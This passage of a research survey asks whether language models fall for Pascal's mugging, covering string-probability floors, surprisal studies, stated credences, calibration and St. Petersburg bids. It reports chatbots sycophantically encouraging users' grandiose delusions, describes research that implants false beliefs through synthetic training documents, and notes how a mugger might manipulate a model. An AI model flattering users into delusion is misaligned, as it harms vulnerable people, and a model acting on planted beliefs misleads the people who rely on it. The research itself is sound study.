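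Domination means that no computable hypothesis can be ignored, but that isn't quite enough to make a prior vulnerable to the mugging. The combined penalty for complexity and leverage also gives every computable hypothesis a positive probability, but that probability shrinks as the payoff grows. The universal prior is vulnerable because its constant depends only on the length of the program.

A transformer doesn't dominate every computable predictor. On the sequence from Sterkenburg's proof, the probability the network assigns to the bits so far at least halves with each new bit, while a program that computes the sequence predicts it with certainty. The ratio between the two probabilities therefore grows past any constant, and dominance requires a constant bound.

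Since a transformer performs a limited amount of computation for each symbol, it can also fail to predict much simpler sequences. For example, a 200-bit program might generate a sequence in which each bit is the result of a calculation that takes a quintillion steps and has no shortcut. The universal prior gives the first 1,000 bits a probability of at least 2⁻²⁰⁰, while a transformer that has to guess each bit gives them about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Some long calculations do have shortcuts. Grau-Moya and colleagues cite a result by Liu and colleagues that a transformer can reproduce T steps of a simple automaton with only about log T layers.

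A context window of fixed length allows only finitely many sequences, and a language model normally assigns each a probability above zero. A constant c therefore exists, but it depends on the network's least probable sequence rather than on the length of any program.

A transformer doesn't dominate every computable distribution as the universal prior does, so domination can't be used to prove that it shares the universal prior's weakness. The transformer could still have that weakness, because the mugger's promise contains no calculation that the network has to finish.

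### Close to the ideal on average

A network might come close enough to the ideal mixture in practice, even without domination. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) analyzes a predictor whose average loss is within η bits of the best possible. The extra error from imperfect training is no more than about η when averaged over environments weighted by their prior probabilities, but it can be as large as about η/w in a single environment with prior weight w.

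The proof makes the predictor worse only where this hardly affects its average loss. Suppose an opening has a one-in-a-million probability. Replacing the next 10,000 predictions after it with coin tosses adds at most 10,000 bits to the loss, but only one time in a million. The average loss therefore rises by at most 0.01 bits, which is barely noticeable. However, in an environment that always starts with this opening, the predictor would be useless for 10,000 symbols.

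The mugger's promise of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ happy days had an illustrative prior of 10⁻³⁰⁷. A predictor whose average loss is within 0.01 bits of the ideal could raise this to about 0.7%, because doing so would take only 0.7% of the probability from everything else. It could also lower the log-probability by as much as 10³⁰⁵ bits, because the extra loss would occur only once in 10³⁰⁷ sequences. A low average loss therefore puts almost no constraint on the credence or the tail exponent.

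Li and Teng also bound the error when the test environments differ from the training ones. If no environment becomes more than C times as common, the error is at most about log C + Cη. This bound is useful when C is 10, but when a mugger approaches the model with his story, a situation with a prior of 10⁻³⁰⁷ becomes certain, so C is 10³⁰⁷ and the bound is useless. Li and Teng suggest reducing C by adding artificial examples of rare but important tasks to the training data. A developer could do the same with muggings, and the model's response would then depend on the answers in those examples.

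No computable predictor can be within any finite η of the universal mixture over sequences of unlimited length. If one were, Li and Teng's theorem would limit its total error on every computable sequence, but every computable predictor has infinite total error on a computable sequence constructed to defeat it.

### Step-by-step reasoning and tools

Language models can do more computation by writing out intermediate steps before they answer. *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026) trains a transformer to execute programs step by step in a small language that can express any computation, with a method for managing the context as the work proceeds. The transformer predicted every symbol correctly on human-written programs that were not in its training data, even when the record of the steps was up to 60 times as long as any in training.

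With enough steps, such a model could work out the bits of a sequence that it couldn't work out in a single pass. But the experiment is limited evidence for Solomonoff induction, because the model could only run calculations that fit in its context window, and the experimenters supplied the programs. Solomonoff induction has to consider all the programs that might have produced a sequence and weigh them against each other.

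An external computer could give the model more memory and let it search for such programs, but the model would also need a rule for when to stop searching. Sterkenburg makes this point about any attempt to approximate Solomonoff's method step by step. A program can produce estimates that eventually settle on the right probability, but it can't compute how close the current estimate is. If a computable rule always ends the search, the model and its tools together form a computable predictor, which will fail on some computable sequence. Without such a rule, the system might never answer the mugger.

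## The probability language models give to sentences about impossible events

Because of how a language model calculates the probability of a string, every short sentence has a minimum probability, including one that promises an impossible number of happy days. Comparisons with Solomonoff induction did not establish that a language model has a similar minimum for simple claims.

### From tokens to sentences

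A language model divides text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. A string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The formal definition in *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) also multiplies by the probability that the text ends there.

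Suppose a model gives "oven" a probability of 0.6 after "She baked the cake in the", and then gives a full stop 0.3. The ending "oven." has a probability of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. If "freezer" gets 0.0005 and the full stop again gets 0.3, the ending "freezer." has a probability of 0.00015. Researchers often report the negative logarithm of a string's probability, called its surprisal, which is higher for less probable text.

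A language model's probabilities predict what people write, and people write many things they don't believe. *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) gives the example of a wizard who plucks a scale from "his fire-breathing", where the next word is very likely to be "dragon" although dragons do not exist. A joke that begins "A horse walks into a" will probably continue with "bar". People also quote claims they don't believe, such as the mugger's threat on pages that discuss Yudkowsky's post. Even factual writing overrepresents unusual events, because people tend to leave out ordinary ones.

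*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) treats a string's probability as depending on both how likely people are to express its message and whether they express it grammatically. GPT-2, an early language model, gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people mostly write about one moon.

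String probabilities also break rules that credences should obey. Someone who gives a credence of 1% to "the mugger will pay" should give 99% to "the mugger will not pay", but the string probabilities of these sentences might be 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹³, which don't add up to 1. Promises of "a googol" days and "10^100" days should get the same credence, since the numbers are equal, but the two strings will almost certainly have different probabilities.

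### The lowest probability a sentence can have

Let V be the number of tokens in the vocabulary and zᵢ the score of token i. Language models usually convert scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + ... + e^(z_V))

Suppose every score lies between −B and B. The numerator is then at least e^(−B). The denominator has V terms, none larger than e^B, so it is at most V × e^B. Every token therefore has a probability of at least

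e^(−B) / (V × e^B) = e^(−2B) / V.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and B = 10, this floor is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ per token. A ten-token string has a probability of at least (2 × 10⁻¹⁴)¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹³⁷.

The sentence "You get 10^10^10 happy days." takes about ten tokens, and its number, a 1 followed by ten billion zeros, is far larger than 10¹³⁷. A tail exponent above about 0.00000001 would already put the string's probability below the floor at this payoff. Adding another "^10" to the promise takes two more tokens, which lowers the floor by a factor of about 10²⁷ but raises the payoff by a vastly larger factor. Along a series of promises like these, string probability falls far more slowly than the payoffs grow.

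Like the universal prior, a language model can give a patternless number far less probability than a number of similar size that has a short description. Suppose a model reads digits in groups of three and can do no better than chance on each group of a patternless 1,000-digit number. It gives each group a probability of about one in 1,000, and the whole number about 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. "10^1000" needs only a few tokens, so its probability can be hundreds of orders of magnitude higher.

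But the floor depends on the length of the text, not of the shortest program that produces it. While the universal prior gives the first million digits of pi a probability of perhaps 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, their floor is about 10^(−4.6 million) when they are written out in groups of three. A ten-word promise has the same floor as ten random words, and an untrained network with the same limit on its scores would have that floor too. The floor comes from the softmax function and does not show that the model favours simple claims.

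B = 10 is only an illustration. A limited context window guarantees that some highest and lowest score exist, but they could be further from zero. With B = 30, the floor on the probability of ten tokens is about 10⁻³¹¹, and a promise of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ days still outweighs that.

A sentence's probability can fall to zero when a model generates text. Software often keeps only the most probable tokens at each step, such as the top 50, and sets the probabilities of the rest to zero before choosing one. Any sentence that needs a discarded token then has no chance of appearing. Rounding can also produce zeros. The smallest positive number in the common 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so if ten token probabilities multiply to 10⁻¹³⁷, a computer using that format would record the product as zero. Researchers avoid this by adding the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities.

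The floor would matter most in a system that used token probabilities as credences. A developer might ask a model whether the mugger will pay and take the probability that the next token is "Yes" as the model's credence. With the values above, that probability could never fall below 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, whatever the mugger promised. An agent that multiplied it by 10¹⁰⁰⁰ happy days would expect at least 10⁹⁸⁶ of them. The model could instead write out its credence as a number, which *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) treats as a separate quantity. A written credence has no such floor, because the model can write "0".

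### Improbable, impossible and inconceivable events

The floor is the lowest probability a model could give a string, and sentences about impossible events may get higher probabilities than that. For *Shades of Zero*, Hu and colleagues wrote 70 sentence openings, such as "chilling a drink using", and gave each one endings from four categories, including impossible and inconceivable events. An impossible event breaks a law of nature but could happen in a story. An inconceivable event makes no literal sense in any world.

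The researchers asked 149 people to sort the events into the categories, with "nonsense" as the label for inconceivable events. Another 50 people rated each event's likelihood from 0 to 100.

| Category | Example | Sorted as intended | Mean likelihood rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | chilling a drink using ice | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | chilling a drink using snow | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | chilling a drink using fire | 63% | 5.0 |
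| Inconceivable | chilling a drink using yesterday | 83% | 4.2 |

People could usually tell impossible events from inconceivable ones, but they rated both as about equally unlikely. Hu and colleagues infer that people don't make the distinction simply by applying a threshold to likelihood.

They then measured the surprisal of each ending in three GPT-2 models and two of Meta's Llama 3 models, ranging from 124 million to 70 billion parameters. They averaged the surprisal over the tokens to avoid penalising long endings. In every model, average surprisal rose from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable endings, and was highest for ungrammatical endings such as "chilling a drink using onto".

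Word frequency does not explain this order. Words such as "yesterday" and "number" are more common than most of the words in the other endings, which should have made the inconceivable endings more probable. Hu and colleagues also tested a model that only counts how often sequences of tokens occur in a collection of 2.6 trillion tokens, and it did not reliably separate the four categories. Many of the sequences never occurred, so they added a tenth of a count to every possible next token to avoid probabilities of zero.

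The gaps between categories are statistically clear but small compared with the numbers in Pascal's mugging. In the largest Llama model, after an adjustment for word frequency, surprisal per token rose by 1.16 from probable to improbable endings, by 1.40 from improbable to impossible and by 1.30 from impossible to inconceivable. If these are natural logarithms, each token of an impossible ending is about a quarter as probable as one of an improbable ending. Over a three-token ending, impossibility lowers the probability by a factor of about 70, which a mugger could offset by increasing the promised payoff by the same factor.

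Surprisal predicted the human likelihood ratings well across all the events, but not among the impossible and inconceivable ones. The models' surprisals for those events varied widely, while people rated nearly all of them close to zero. So differences in the probabilities models give these sentences don't match differences in how likely people think the events are.

### Impossible sentences that rank above unlikely ones

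In most text, words that describe possible events also tend to fit the topic. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, separated the two by using sentences that differ in a single word. For example, "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" can end with:

- "doctor", which is typical and related to the topic
- "patient", which is possible and related, but not typical
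- "guest", which is possible, but neither typical nor related
- "medication", which is impossible but related
- "stamp", which is both impossible and unrelated.

Michaelov and colleagues compared the probabilities that dozens of language models gave to possible and impossible sentences. The models came from ten families, including Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5. All were base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training to answer questions. Every impossible sentence gave an inanimate thing a role that only a living being can fill. A model was correct if it gave the possible sentence in a pair the higher probability, so guessing would be right half the time. Each English comparison used 154 pairs.

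| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Accuracy of Llama 3 8B | Range across all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 100% | 95.5–100% |
| doctor | medication | 98.1% | 85.8–98.1% |
| patient | stamp | 95.5% | 87.1–98.7% |
| patient | medication | 76.1% | 69.0–79.4% |
| guest | stamp | 79.4% | 68.4–84.5% |
| guest | medication | 31.0% | 16.8–42.6% |

In English, every model did worse than chance when the possible word was atypical and unrelated and the impossible word was related. In Mandarin, with 57 pairs per comparison, accuracy on the same test ranged from 22.4% to 50%. Relatedness and typicality both affected accuracy in English even after an adjustment for word frequency, which also had an effect.

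Larger models did no better. Michaelov and colleagues tested the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and have versions saved at many points during training. With training, accuracy generally improved on the easier comparisons but could fall on the hardest one. On the hardest comparison, the 6.9-billion-parameter model was right for 46.5% of the pairs before training, when its weights were random, and for 28.4% at the end. Learning which words belong together apparently made the impossible sentences more probable.

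A mugger could exploit a victim who treated a string's probability as a credence in what the string describes. If he worded an impossible promise fluently, it could get a higher probability than a clumsy description of something that happens occasionally.

### Why the two studies differ

Both studies tested Llama 3 8B, so a difference between models cannot explain why the results differ. The model separated the categories in *Shades of Zero* but ranked most of the impossible sentences higher in the hardest comparison of *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*.

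Most of the difference comes from the sentences each study used. Michaelov and colleagues deliberately chose pairs in which the topic favoured the impossible word, whereas Hu and colleagues did not set out to make impossible endings fit the topic better than improbable ones. For example, snow is an odd way to chill a drink, but it fits the topic because it is cold. For Llama 3 8B, the gap between improbable and inconceivable endings in *Shades of Zero* corresponds to a factor of about 12 per token. If a similar gap separates "guest" from "medication", the mention of a disease only has to make "medication" more than 12 times as probable, relative to "guest", to reverse the order.

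The measures differ too. *Shades of Zero* mainly reports averages for each category, which can be in the right order even if many individual pairs are not. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because comparisons within individual items mostly followed the same order. Michaelov and colleagues also used the total probability of each sentence, which penalises words that split into several tokens, while Hu and colleagues used an average per token.

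The studies also use the word "impossible" differently. A stamp that discovers a cure breaks a rule about what kind of thing can discover, so it is closer to baking a cake inside a sigh, which *Shades of Zero* classes as inconceivable, than to baking one inside a freezer. This makes the failures more surprising, because inconceivable endings had the lowest probabilities of that paper's four categories.

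### Signals inside the models

A model might distinguish possible from impossible events internally even when its string probabilities do not. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for this distinction in a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes a sentence. They took pairs of sentences from *Shades of Zero*, such as a probable and an impossible one with the same opening, and subtracted the activations for one from those for the other. They then averaged these differences to get a direction they could use to classify new sentences.

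They tested these directions on other collections of sentences, including the English ones Michaelov and colleagues had used. In the five models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions classified sentences at least as well as string probability did. The directions remained reliable on pairs in which the topic favoured the wrong word, while string probability was systematically wrong. Results were mixed in smaller models.

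The directions also seem to affect what a model writes. When Lepori and colleagues added the direction for inconceivable events to Gemma 2 2B's activations, the most likely completion of "Someone fed the child with a" changed from "spoon" to "smile". They describe this evidence as preliminary.

Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, found a related signal in a newer model, Gemma 3 4B. Lee used 85 statements based on philosophical puzzles, such as a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations separated coherent statements from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 79%, where chance is 50%. A classifier using only text length reached 54%. When asked to label the statements, the model labeled 58 of the 85 as paradoxes, including 8 of the 17 coherent ones. The study is small, and all the coherent statements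 were written as controls, so the classifier may have detected some other difference between the two groups.

The question for Pascal's mugging is whether such a signal weakens or strengthens as a claim gets bigger. In one example of this, Lepori and colleagues used data on which events people call possible to train two simple statistical models. Both predict the share of people who would call an event possible, one from Gemma 2 9B's activations and the other from its string probabilities.

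| Event | Predicted from activations | Predicted from string probability | People who called it possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay awake for 5 hours | 94% | 59% | 100% |
| Stay awake for 5 days | 67% | 63% | 53% |
| Stay awake for 5 years | 25% | 60% | 5% |

The prediction from string probability hardly changes between five hours and five years, although five years is almost 9,000 times as long. The prediction from activations falls, but much more slowly than the duration grows. If this prediction and the human answers were credences, their tail exponents would be about 0.15 and 0.33, respectively. But neither is a credence, and the share of people who call an event possible can be far higher than the probability any of them would give it. Three durations are also too few to show what would happen at 10¹⁰⁰⁰ years.

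## The credence language models state in extraordinary claims

The simplest way to find out how much credence a language model gives an extraordinary claim is to ask it for a number. Unlike a string probability, this number is about the claim rather than its wording. But the model generates the number as text, so it may not match other signs of what the model treats as true.

### Ways to measure a credence

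*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) asked 241 models how likely it is that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Kauk asked for a number between 0 and 1, with as many decimal places as the model needed, and averaged five answers from each model.

Another method uses the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used prompts of the form "Is Hogwarts real or fictional? It is" and measured how likely the model was to continue with "real" rather than "fictional". The philosophical paper *Are language models rational?* (2024) warns that simple ways of converting such probabilities into credences give numbers that are too low. For example, a model might divide its probability between "Yes", "True" and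 "Correct", so the probability of "Yes" alone would understate its credence.

Researchers can also train a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's activations whether a statement is true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained one on 200 quiz questions with true and false answers. A probe trained on so few examples can return a probability of one in a billion, but that number would be an extrapolation.

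These methods often disagree. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated with internal confidence in 30 models on 10 tasks. The two were more likely to correlate on easier tasks and in stronger base models. Instruction tuning often raised stated confidence without reliably making it more accurate. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe on a small forecasting model was better calibrated than the model's stated probabilities. The average gap between probability and outcome was 4.4 percentage points for the probe and 9.3 for the stated probabilities.

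Most of this research measures a model's confidence in its own answers, whereas the mugger asks the model to judge someone else's claim. An error of a few percentage points would also be enormous when the credence ought to be one in a trillion.

### Whether stated credences obey the rules of probability

Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a news source is careful. It also says that the source's report is true with a probability of 90% if the source is careful and 50% if it is careless. Its credence in the report should then be

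0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78.

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven recent models on problems like this one, asking for each probability in a separate conversation. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct answer differed from the calculated one by less than 2 percentage points on average. The differences were larger for Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and they persisted when Potash reworded the questions.

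*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) applied a stricter test and found that at most 0.21% of the sets of probabilities it measured were exactly coherent. Modest adjustments would typically have made the others coherent.

Whether a change is modest depends on the size of the credence. Adding one percentage point hardly changes a credence of 50%, but it multiplies a credence of one in a million by about 10,000. Potash's test doesn't cover such small credences. The correct answers lay between 10% and 90%, and the scoring treated any response below 1% as 1%. A model that directly stated a credence of one in a million, but whose other answers implied one in a trillion, would have scored as perfectly consistent.

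Perfect coherence would not determine the tail exponent. A promise of at least a million happy days can't be more likely to be kept than a promise of at least a thousand, but it can be equally likely. A model that gave both a credence of one in a million would be coherent, and its tail exponent over that range would be 0.

### Calibration near zero

A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 10% happen about 10% of the time. The model in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* was nearly calibrated for probabilities below 50% but overconfident above that. When it stated 93%, it was right 70% of the time. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 was almost perfectly calibrated up to about 70%.

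Forecasting tests are too small to check the credences that matter for Pascal's mugging. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) used 1,367 events. If a model gave each of that many events a probability of one in a million when the true probability was one in a thousand, there would be about a 25% chance that none would happen and the model would seem well calibrated. Checking a forecast of one in a million takes millions of similar events, and no experiment could check a credence of 10⁻³⁰⁷.

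The Brier score, a common way of scoring forecasts, also rewards a model little for distinguishing between tiny probabilities. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. When an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% has a penalty of 0.0001, so lowering the forecast to one in a billion reduces the penalty by less than 0.0001.

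*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) recommends scoring forecasts of extreme outcomes too. In its tests, which covered COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation, more capable models recognised growth more accurately and raised their estimates of how far it might go. The higher estimates improved forecasts when the outcome was extreme but worsened them in the more common cases when it wasn't. These estimates were for levels with a one-in-ten chance of being exceeded, a far higher probability than those in Pascal's mugging.

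Models also tend to hedge. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) gives an example in which OpenAI's o3 estimated the probability that the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. It lowered its estimate from 98% to 97% to allow for "low-but-non-zero unknowns". The record stood, so the hedge made the forecast slightly less accurate. If a model made a similar allowance for the mugger's claim, its credence in the claim would be at least 1%, whatever he promised.

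*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tested a standard correction for hedging, which multiplies the log-odds of each forecast, log(p/(1 − p)), by √3 (about 1.73). This moves forecasts away from 50%, and it made the Brier score 1.7% worse. For tiny probabilities, the log-odds are almost the same as log p, so the correction roughly raises the probability to the power of 1.73. A credence of one in a million becomes about one in 25 billion, and a tail exponent of 0.6 becomes 1.04. The correction could therefore stop the mugger from winning by naming a bigger number, while hardly affecting accuracy on ordinary questions.

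### Rounding to favourite numbers

When models state their confidence, they mostly use a few numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer test questions and rate their confidence in each answer as a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common ratings made up 78% to 92% of its total. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence at 100 for 68% of its answers, but only 79% of those answers were correct. The preference for round numbers persisted on irregular scales.

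This experiment doesn't show which numbers near zero models give most often, because a scale of whole percentages has nothing between 0 and 1%. Kauk allowed smaller numbers, but the models rarely gave them. Their median estimate of the risk from AI was 10%. The middle 90% of models gave averages between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the middle 90% of human AI researchers who answered the same question gave estimates between 0% and 70%. Because Kauk analysed averages of five answers, the results don't show whether individual answers clustered on a few values. Kauk suspects that the models were largely repeating what people had written, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

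Rounding has a huge effect on the mugging. Suppose that a mugger claims he can save 10¹⁰⁰ lives, and that a careful reasoner would give this a credence of 10⁻¹²⁰. The offer is then worth far less than one expected life. A model that rounds its answer could reach a very different conclusion:

| Stated credence | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10⁹⁸ |
| One in a million | 10⁹⁴ |
| 10⁻¹²⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ |
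| 0 | 0 |

If the model must answer in whole percentages, it can choose only the top row or the bottom row. If it states zero, the expected number of lives saved is zero, and the mugger gets nothing however many lives he offers.

Averaging several answers can undo this protection. If a model states zero four times and one in a million once, the average is one in 5 million, and the expected number of lives is 2 × 10⁹³. The software that reads the answers can have the opposite effect by rounding a stated credence such as 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ to zero.

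A stated zero is also less final than a prior of zero, because a model could answer "0" to one question and "1%" to the next, after the mugger adds detail to his story.

If a model uses only a finite set of numbers and never gives a bigger promise more credence than a smaller one, its credence must either reach zero or stop falling at some positive number as the promise grows. In the second case the tail exponent is 0 from that point on, so the mugger can win. A model could avoid both outcomes by reusing the mugger's number and answering "less than one in 3↑↑↑↑3", which amounts to a leverage penalty. But the question would have to allow an answer in words or symbols, and Kauk's format required a decimal number.

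### How credence responds to assertion

The mugger offers no evidence except his word. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, measured how much one new sentence changes the probabilities that models give to statements about everyday scenes. The sentence moved the probability in the expected direction by an average of 16 to 29 percentage points, depending on which of 15 model set-ups was tested. In 13 of the set-ups, the change was 2 to 9 points smaller when the sentence began with "Someone said that" than when it began with "Here is something else you learned". So most of these models gave hearsay only slightly less weight. Jhang didn't test extraordinary claims, which might move the probability far less.

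Slocum and colleagues tried to make models accept 24 false claims, ranging from plausible news events to gravity following an inverse-cube law instead of an inverse-square one. In the most successful method, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated a single false claim as true. They mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages.

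The models then used most of the false facts in their work. One had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and it used the higher temperature in code for a smart oven. The most implausible facts were less firmly implanted. The model trained on the inverse-cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the error in a text. In another model, longer reasoning did not consistently weaken the implanted beliefs.

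A standard probe classified most of the implanted facts as true; the main exceptions were the most implausible ones. But when Slocum and colleagues trained a probe specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from truths, it detected most of the falsehoods and missed only the most plausible.

The mugger can talk to a model but can't train it, so the prompts that Slocum and colleagues tested are a better comparison. They had another model write 20 prompts for each false fact, each as convincing as possible, and used the one that worked best. The prompted models applied the false facts in their tasks but often abandoned them when a second model argued against them. A model may act on a claim in a prompt without believing it, so its actions are weak evidence of a high credence.

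Sutradhar and Roger tried to remove this difference by training a small model to believe whatever appeared between two markers in its prompt. On simple questions, the model treated new false facts as true, without mentioning the prompt, 9% of the time before training and 86% after training on 10,000 other facts. It still tended to abandon blatantly false facts when a user challenged them. A mugger who could write between those markers might easily persuade such a model, but the researchers deliberately trained it to be credulous.

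Both studies report the share of answers that agree with a false fact, not the model's credence in it. A model that gives the inverse-cube law a 51% chance and one that gives it a 100% chance might both use it in every physics problem.

Some chatbots have endorsed grandiose claims without any such training. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) cites the Human Line Project, which has documented almost 300 cases in which long conversations with chatbots made people highly confident in outlandish beliefs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined such conversations and found that the chatbots typically encouraged users' sense of their own grandeur.

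These cases show that a chatbot can support an extraordinary claim over a long conversation. They don't show how often this happens, because people whose chatbots dismissed such a claim have little reason to report it. They also don't show how likely the model thinks the claim is. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling* attributes the problem to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and a sycophantic model could praise a theory even if it would give that theory a very low probability when asked neutrally. One could test this by presenting the same theory to the model in a new conversation, as a stranger's work, and asking how likely it is to be true.

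### The unmeasured tail exponent

No published study appears to have varied the size of a promised payoff and recorded the credence a model states, so nobody has measured a tail exponent for stated credences. *Heuristics when LLMs play a betting game* (kosti, undated blog post) describes a related experiment, which offers models bets with different payouts and infers the models' probabilities from their choices. But a larger payout in this game doesn't make the bet less likely to win, whereas in Pascal's mugging the size of the promise is a reason to doubt it.

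The existing results are compatible with very different exponents. They are also compatible with a model answering zero to every absurd promise, in which case the exponent is undefined. Neither good calibration on ordinary questions nor resistance to false facts can distinguish between these possibilities.

An experimenter could test this directly and inexpensively by telling a model the same story many times, changing only the number of happy days from a thousand to a million, then to 10¹⁰⁰ and 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and letting it answer in any notation. The experimenter would have to count answers of zero separately, since averaging them with the others would hide how often the model assigns the promise no chance. Adding patternless numbers of similar size would also test whether the model, like the universal prior, assigns higher probability to numbers with short descriptions.

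The main difficulty would be that the models' training data probably includes discussions of Pascal's mugging. A model that recognises the thought experiment might repeat a published solution, such as the leverage penalty, but respond differently to an unfamiliar offer of the same size. The story would therefore have to avoid muggers, magic powers and 3↑↑↑↑3.

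## How language models choose when the possible payoff has no limit

A small credence in a vast payoff leads to Pascal's mugging only if the model, or the software that uses it, multiplies the two. The St. Petersburg game can test whether this happens, because its payoff has no limit and its probabilities are known.

In the version played for money, the player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if heads comes on the first toss and doubles with each extra toss. As in the version played for Utils, each possible toss adds the same amount to the expected payoff, here $1, so the total is infinite. Someone who chose purely by expected payoff would pay any price to play, yet people usually offer only a few dollars.

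The game's tail exponent is 1, and nearly all its expected payoff comes from prizes that players almost never win. For example, the chance of winning more than $1 million is about one in 500,000.

### What 28 models offered to pay

*Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 language models for the most they would pay to play. The models included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The prompt explained the rules and asked for a single number in dollars, giving 10, 20 and 100 as examples. Each model answered 10 times at temperature 0, where it picks the most probable token at every step, and 30 times at temperature 0.7, where it sometimes picks others. The study used each model's median answer.

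At a temperature of 0, 25 of the 28 models named a finite price, and the median was $20. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 models did, and the median was $10. At both temperatures, the rest answered that they would pay an infinite amount.

The models bid low even though they could work out the game's expected value. Huang and colleagues had already excluded models that couldn't, such as Llama 3 70B and Gemma 2 27B. When a prompt told the models to calculate the expected value before naming a price, 23 of the 28 still named a finite price at both temperatures.

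Huang and colleagues then changed the game in four ways. In the first, the game stopped after 20 tosses. In the second, the player had $10,000 and could play 100 times, at the same price each time. In the third, they told the model that it had $100 or $10,000 and could play once. In the fourth, they told it that it worked in Washington as a farm-product sorter, a nurse or a computer systems manager. The table shows how many of the 28 models gave the answer they treated as following the mathematics to its limit.

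| Game | Answer at the mathematical limit | Asked directly (temperature 0 / 0.7) | Expected value calculated first (0 / 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | an infinite price | 3 / 2 | 5 / 5 |
| 20 tosses at most | $21 | 25 / 26 | 25 / 25 |
| 100 plays with $10,000 | $100 per play | 15 / 13 | 22 / 22 |
| One play with $100 or $10,000 | all the money | 13 / 13 | 18 / 19 |
| Assigned job | an infinite price | 0 / 0 | 2 / 3 |

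The categories are slightly loose. The count for the 20-toss game, for instance, also includes any infinite or impossible bids.

### Paying more for a worse game

In the 20-toss game, each toss adds $1 to the expected payoff as before. A player has a 1/2²⁰ chance of never getting heads and then receives 2²⁰ dollars, which adds one more dollar. The expected payoff is therefore $21, and nearly every model bid that amount.

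This is a strange answer from a model that bid $10 for the original game, which is at least as good however the coin lands and better if the first 20 tosses are all tails. The medians imply that at least 11 of the 28 models bid more for the worse game.

The difference between the two games resembles a mugger's offer. The original game adds about a one-in-a-million chance of winning a larger prize, and this chance has infinite expected value. An agent that multiplied probability by payoff would give up everything it owned for that chance, but these models bid less when the game included it. They seem to have calculated the expected value when it was finite and done something else when it was infinite.

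The results look different in the versions with a budget. Around half the models offered $100 for each of 100 plays, which commits the entire $10,000. By a rough calculation, a player who does this loses money about 98 times out of 100, because breaking even usually takes a single prize of $16,384 or more. Thirteen models also bid everything they had, or an infinite amount, in at least one version of the single-play game. A model that pays $10,000 for one play has a 1 in 8,192 chance of getting its money back.

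Many models that seem cautious in the original game would stake everything on a remote chance when the prompt gives them a definite sum. Telling the models to start by calculating the expected value raised the number that committed the whole budget in the repeated game from 15 to 22 at a temperature of 0. A mugger might therefore do better by asking a model to calculate the expected value of his offer before deciding, though nobody seems to have tested this.

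Mentioning a job had the opposite effect. No model named an infinite price in this variant, even those that had in the original game. But most models did not adjust their bids sensibly to the job's salary. Only four models at a temperature of 0, and six at 0.7, bid more as the salary rose from about $37,000 to $119,000 to $235,000.

### Attempts to make the bids more human

Huang and colleagues classed a pattern of bids as human-like if the bids changed in the direction that earlier research on people suggests. They did not give people the same prompts. At a temperature of 0, adding the words "Imagine you are a human" raised the number of human-like patterns across the four variants from 13 to 27 out of 112, and lowered the number at the mathematical limit from 53 to 40. But most patterns stayed in the same category, and in the original game the instruction raised seven bids and lowered four.

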